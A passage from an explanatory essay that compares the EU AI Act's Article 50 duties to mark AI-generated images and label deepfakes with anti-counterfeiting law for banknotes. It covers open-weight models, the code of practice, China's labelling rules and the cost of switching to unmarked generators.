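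*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) also objects that Article 50 requires no shared test of the marks, no independent audit and no detector outside the companies' control. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, similarly expects providers to rely on their own testing at first, because there are no agreed benchmarks. The company that would pay the fine therefore also measures how well its own mark works. Banknotes get more independent scrutiny, since anyone can buy a counting machine and see which notes it rejects.

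### Criminal law on the tools of forgery

Directive 2014/62/EU requires EU countries to punish making and passing counterfeit euros and other currencies. They must also punish fraudulently making, obtaining or possessing equipment, computer programs or data "peculiarly adapted" to counterfeiting, and fraudulently making or holding security features such as holograms and watermarks. The maximum sentence for making counterfeit money must be at least eight years. The directive sets no such minimum for the tool offences, but national law must allow for prison. Police can therefore arrest someone who has a false plate and intends to use it, even if he has not yet printed any notes.

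An engraved plate for a €50 note is specially adapted to counterfeiting, whereas nearly everyone who owns an inkjet printer uses it for something else. An image generator is more like the printer, and a law against possessing image generators would mostly catch illustrators and students. Software written to strip or forge provenance marks is a better counterpart to the plate, but the AI Act does not make it an offence to write or possess it. Such an offence would need careful wording, since researchers write the same software to test watermarks.

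The directive also requires countries to punish people who use lawful printing facilities to make notes without the issuing authority's permission. Alves Reis did this in 1925, when he ordered Portuguese notes from the genuine printer. Horshack similarly used a genuine Nikon to sign a false picture, but Article 50 wouldn't cover that signature because it applies to AI output, not camera signatures.

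### Who can buy a banknote press

The directive does not determine who may buy a press. That is mainly up to the few companies that make them. Nanto told the US Congress that these companies generally sell only to governments, but private security printers also have presses, as Waterlow & Sons did. The European Central Bank accredits the printers of euro notes and the makers of their protected components, which adds a check on the supply of paper and ink.

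This system is loose compared with controls on weapons exports, but the small market helps. A maker with a few dozen likely customers can find out who they are, and an unknown buyer will have to explain an order for a 57-ton machine. Buyers also need spare parts and trained engineers for years, so the maker keeps some hold over them. The supernotes show that the system can still fail.

### Generators that anyone can download

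Some developers publish the weights of their image models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model at home, modify it and pass on copies. Nobody can vet these users as a press maker can vet its buyers, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone misuses them.

The Commission's guidelines cover part of this gap. A complete AI system released under an open-source licence has to mark its output like any other system. A developer that releases only a model has no such duty, though the Commission encourages it to build in marking. A company that offers a service based on somebody else's model can become the provider and have to mark the output, as Conventus Law explains. The table applies these rules to four people making a deepfake.

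| Who makes it, and how | Who must mark the file | Who must label the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| An advertising agency, with a large online service | The service | The agency |
| A private person, with the same service | The service | Nobody |
| A private person, on a website built on a downloaded model | The website's operator | Nobody |
| A private person, running a bare model at home | Probably nobody | Nobody |

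Private, non-professional users are exempt from the deployer's duties under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's examples of exempt use include posting deepfakes on social media. A person could therefore make a convincing fake of a politician at home and post it without anyone breaching Article 50, though that person might well have broken other laws.

Even when a developer does release a complete system with marking, the user can often switch it off by editing the code.

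According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code, from December 2025, suggested a stronger measure, which was to encode marks in a model's weights during training. The model would then produce marked pictures whatever software ran it. A user could still try to train the mark out, but that takes more skill than deleting a line of code. In April 2026 the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) named the requirements for open-weight models as one of four areas where the draft needed strengthening. According to Freshfields, the final version softened the requirements for models instead. One likely reason is that Article 50 applies only to systems, which left the drafters little legal basis for demanding more from people who publish models.

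### How many generators mark their output

Before the law required marks, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image systems and found adequate watermarking in only 19 and adequate deepfake labelling in four.

The European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the providers' section of the code by 18 November, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is not a count of image generators that mark their output, since the list includes Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, and companies that sell marking tools can sign too. Black Forest Labs, a German company that publishes downloadable image models, is a more significant signatory. It can mark pictures made on its own service, but its signature doesn't bind people who have already downloaded its models.

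The share of generators with adequate watermarking is also a poor guide to the share of AI pictures that are marked. Google was already marking billions of files, so if the 31 systems without adequate watermarking produced few pictures, most AI pictures may have had a mark even before the duty applied. But someone who wants to deceive people needs only one generator that doesn't add a mark.

### Removing or forging a mark

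The AI Act doesn't make it an offence to remove or forge a mark. It requires providers to mark AI output and deployers to label certain content, but a private person who strips a watermark is neither a provider nor a deployer. A professional who strips one must still label the picture if it is a deepfake.

The code fills a little of this gap through contracts. IPTC reports that signatories must include a term forbidding users to intentionally strip metadata from AI content. A company could presumably close the account of a customer who did so, but the term doesn't bind someone who finds the picture on social media and has no contract with the company. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud, which usually depend on what the person did with the picture. Under the counterfeiting rules, by contrast, someone can go to prison for possessing false holograms even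 if they haven't cheated anyone.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, do prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and providing tools or services that help others do so. The ban on tools resembles the EU's rule on counterfeiting equipment, but the labelling rules leave penalties to other laws. AI services must add visible labels to content that might mislead people and put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. Users can ask for a file without the visible label if the service has told them about their responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months. This exception is sensible for honest users, but it also provides a legal way to get a picture that looks unlabelled.

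### Whether the duty is worth having

The case for Article 50 is that most people use large services, which have the engineers to add a watermark and face a fine of 3% of turnover if they don't. The effects also reach beyond Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reported that Anthropic began marking its model's output everywhere after signing the code. People who spread fakes are also often careless, as the false pictures of Mitch McConnell and the British home secretary showed.

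The case against the marking duty is that anyone who means to deceive will use a tool that adds no mark. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute made this point about an earlier, voluntary industry pledge, noting in Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* that it did nothing about open-source models that don't add Content Credentials. Article 50 goes further, because it is binding and covers open-source systems, but it still doesn't cover a bare model on a home computer.

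The duty's effect depends on how much it costs to switch to a generator that doesn't mark its output. Suppose a person needs ten hours to install a downloadable one and learn to use it, and values the time at $20 an hour (invented figures). For a prankster who wants one picture, that comes to $200, so he will probably use the marked service on his phone instead. For a propaganda office that wants 10,000 pictures, it comes to 2 cents each. The office also has no warehouse for police to find, unlike a banknote forger, so the duty barely affects the people who produce the most fakes.

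The duty might even help forgers whose generators add no marks. As more honest AI pictures are marked, viewers have more reason to believe an unmarked one, including a fake. This is a good reason not to tell the public that unmarked pictures are real, but a weak argument against marking, which is cheap and exposes many fakes by people who would never have looked for another tool.
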